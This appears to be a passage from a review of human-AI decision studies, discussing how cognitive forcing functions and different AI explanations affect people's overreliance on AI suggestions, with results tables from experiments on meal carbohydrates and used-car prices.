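Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed from medicine the idea of slowing people down with what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that prompt doctors to reconsider a first impression. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with one that had fewer but a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and listed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the system missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

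Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note on the system's confidence. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Suggestion and explanation with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
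| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, and people corrected over three times as many of the system's errors. They still did much worse on the meals the system got wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly.

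Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the people who caught more of the system's errors must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that in those cases people were correct about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing function and 72 per cent without one. If the system had been right about 90 per cent of the meals, people would have been slightly less accurate with the forcing functions (63 per cent compared with 66).

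All the groups with AI help saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped. People who chose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion may have corrected errors just because they already had an answer. To find out, researchers would need to combine forcing functions with suggestions that have no explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't. When the system was wrong, the forcing functions raised accuracy from 8 to 29 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second. The groups' gains differed more on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement. Accuracy on that measure rose from 2 to 11 per cent in the first group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the second, where the increase was not significant. Designs that make people think may therefore be less helpful to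 those who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

### Gains from following the AI more often

An ordinary explanation can also raise accuracy without exposing any errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each price from photographs and technical details, and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the details alone. Half of each group also saw written explanations.

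| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 points |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 points |

Mishra and colleagues call this measure appropriate reliance, but with two possible answers it is the same as accuracy. The average gain was statistically significant in their planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), but would be borderline in the more usual two-sided test.

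People with explanations accepted 74.6 per cent of right verdicts, compared with 69.9 per cent without. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong ones, 62.3 compared with 60.0 per cent. Mishra and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the two increases did not differ significantly. Accuracy rose mainly because three quarters of the verdicts were right. If only half had been right, the same changes would have raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Every group would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them 75 per cent accurate.

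The separate verdicts were supposed to warn people when the photographs and the technical details supported different answers, but people ignored the disagreements. They did follow the AI more often when the verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Relying on agreement could work better outside the experiment, where agreement between two sources is usually some evidence that an answer is right.

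### Whether people valued the explanations that helped

In the maze experiments, people's preferences matched what helped them. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured those preferences in a separate experiment by how much pay people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits per maze with only the suggested exit and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which people had no preference between the two.

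People gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. Still, this method could help researchers avoid judging only afterwards whether an explanation was easy enough to check. They could measure what people would give up for an explanation, use that to predict how much it will reduce overreliance, and then run the experiment.

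Ratings were less reliable in the experiment with exam problems. In 83 per cent of cases, people said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72 per cent for arguments on both sides, 64 per cent for summaries and 57 per cent for full traces. Yet people who saw full traces were as accurate as those in any other group.

The researchers also compared judgements by whether the person had found the explanation helpful. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. The pattern was reversed for arguments on both sides, with accuracy of 64 per cent when people found them helpful and 51 per cent when they didn't. Chance could explain either difference. If the pattern is real, people may call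 a trace helpful when it has persuaded them, and a two-sided explanation helpful when they have used it to decide.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing functions significantly more complex. On average, they also trusted the system less with forcing functions (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91 without) and were less willing to use it often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The results show more clearly that people who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, caught fewer of its errors. That could reflect differences between people as much as between designs, since someone who distrusts a system is likely both to reject more of its advice and to want to use it less.
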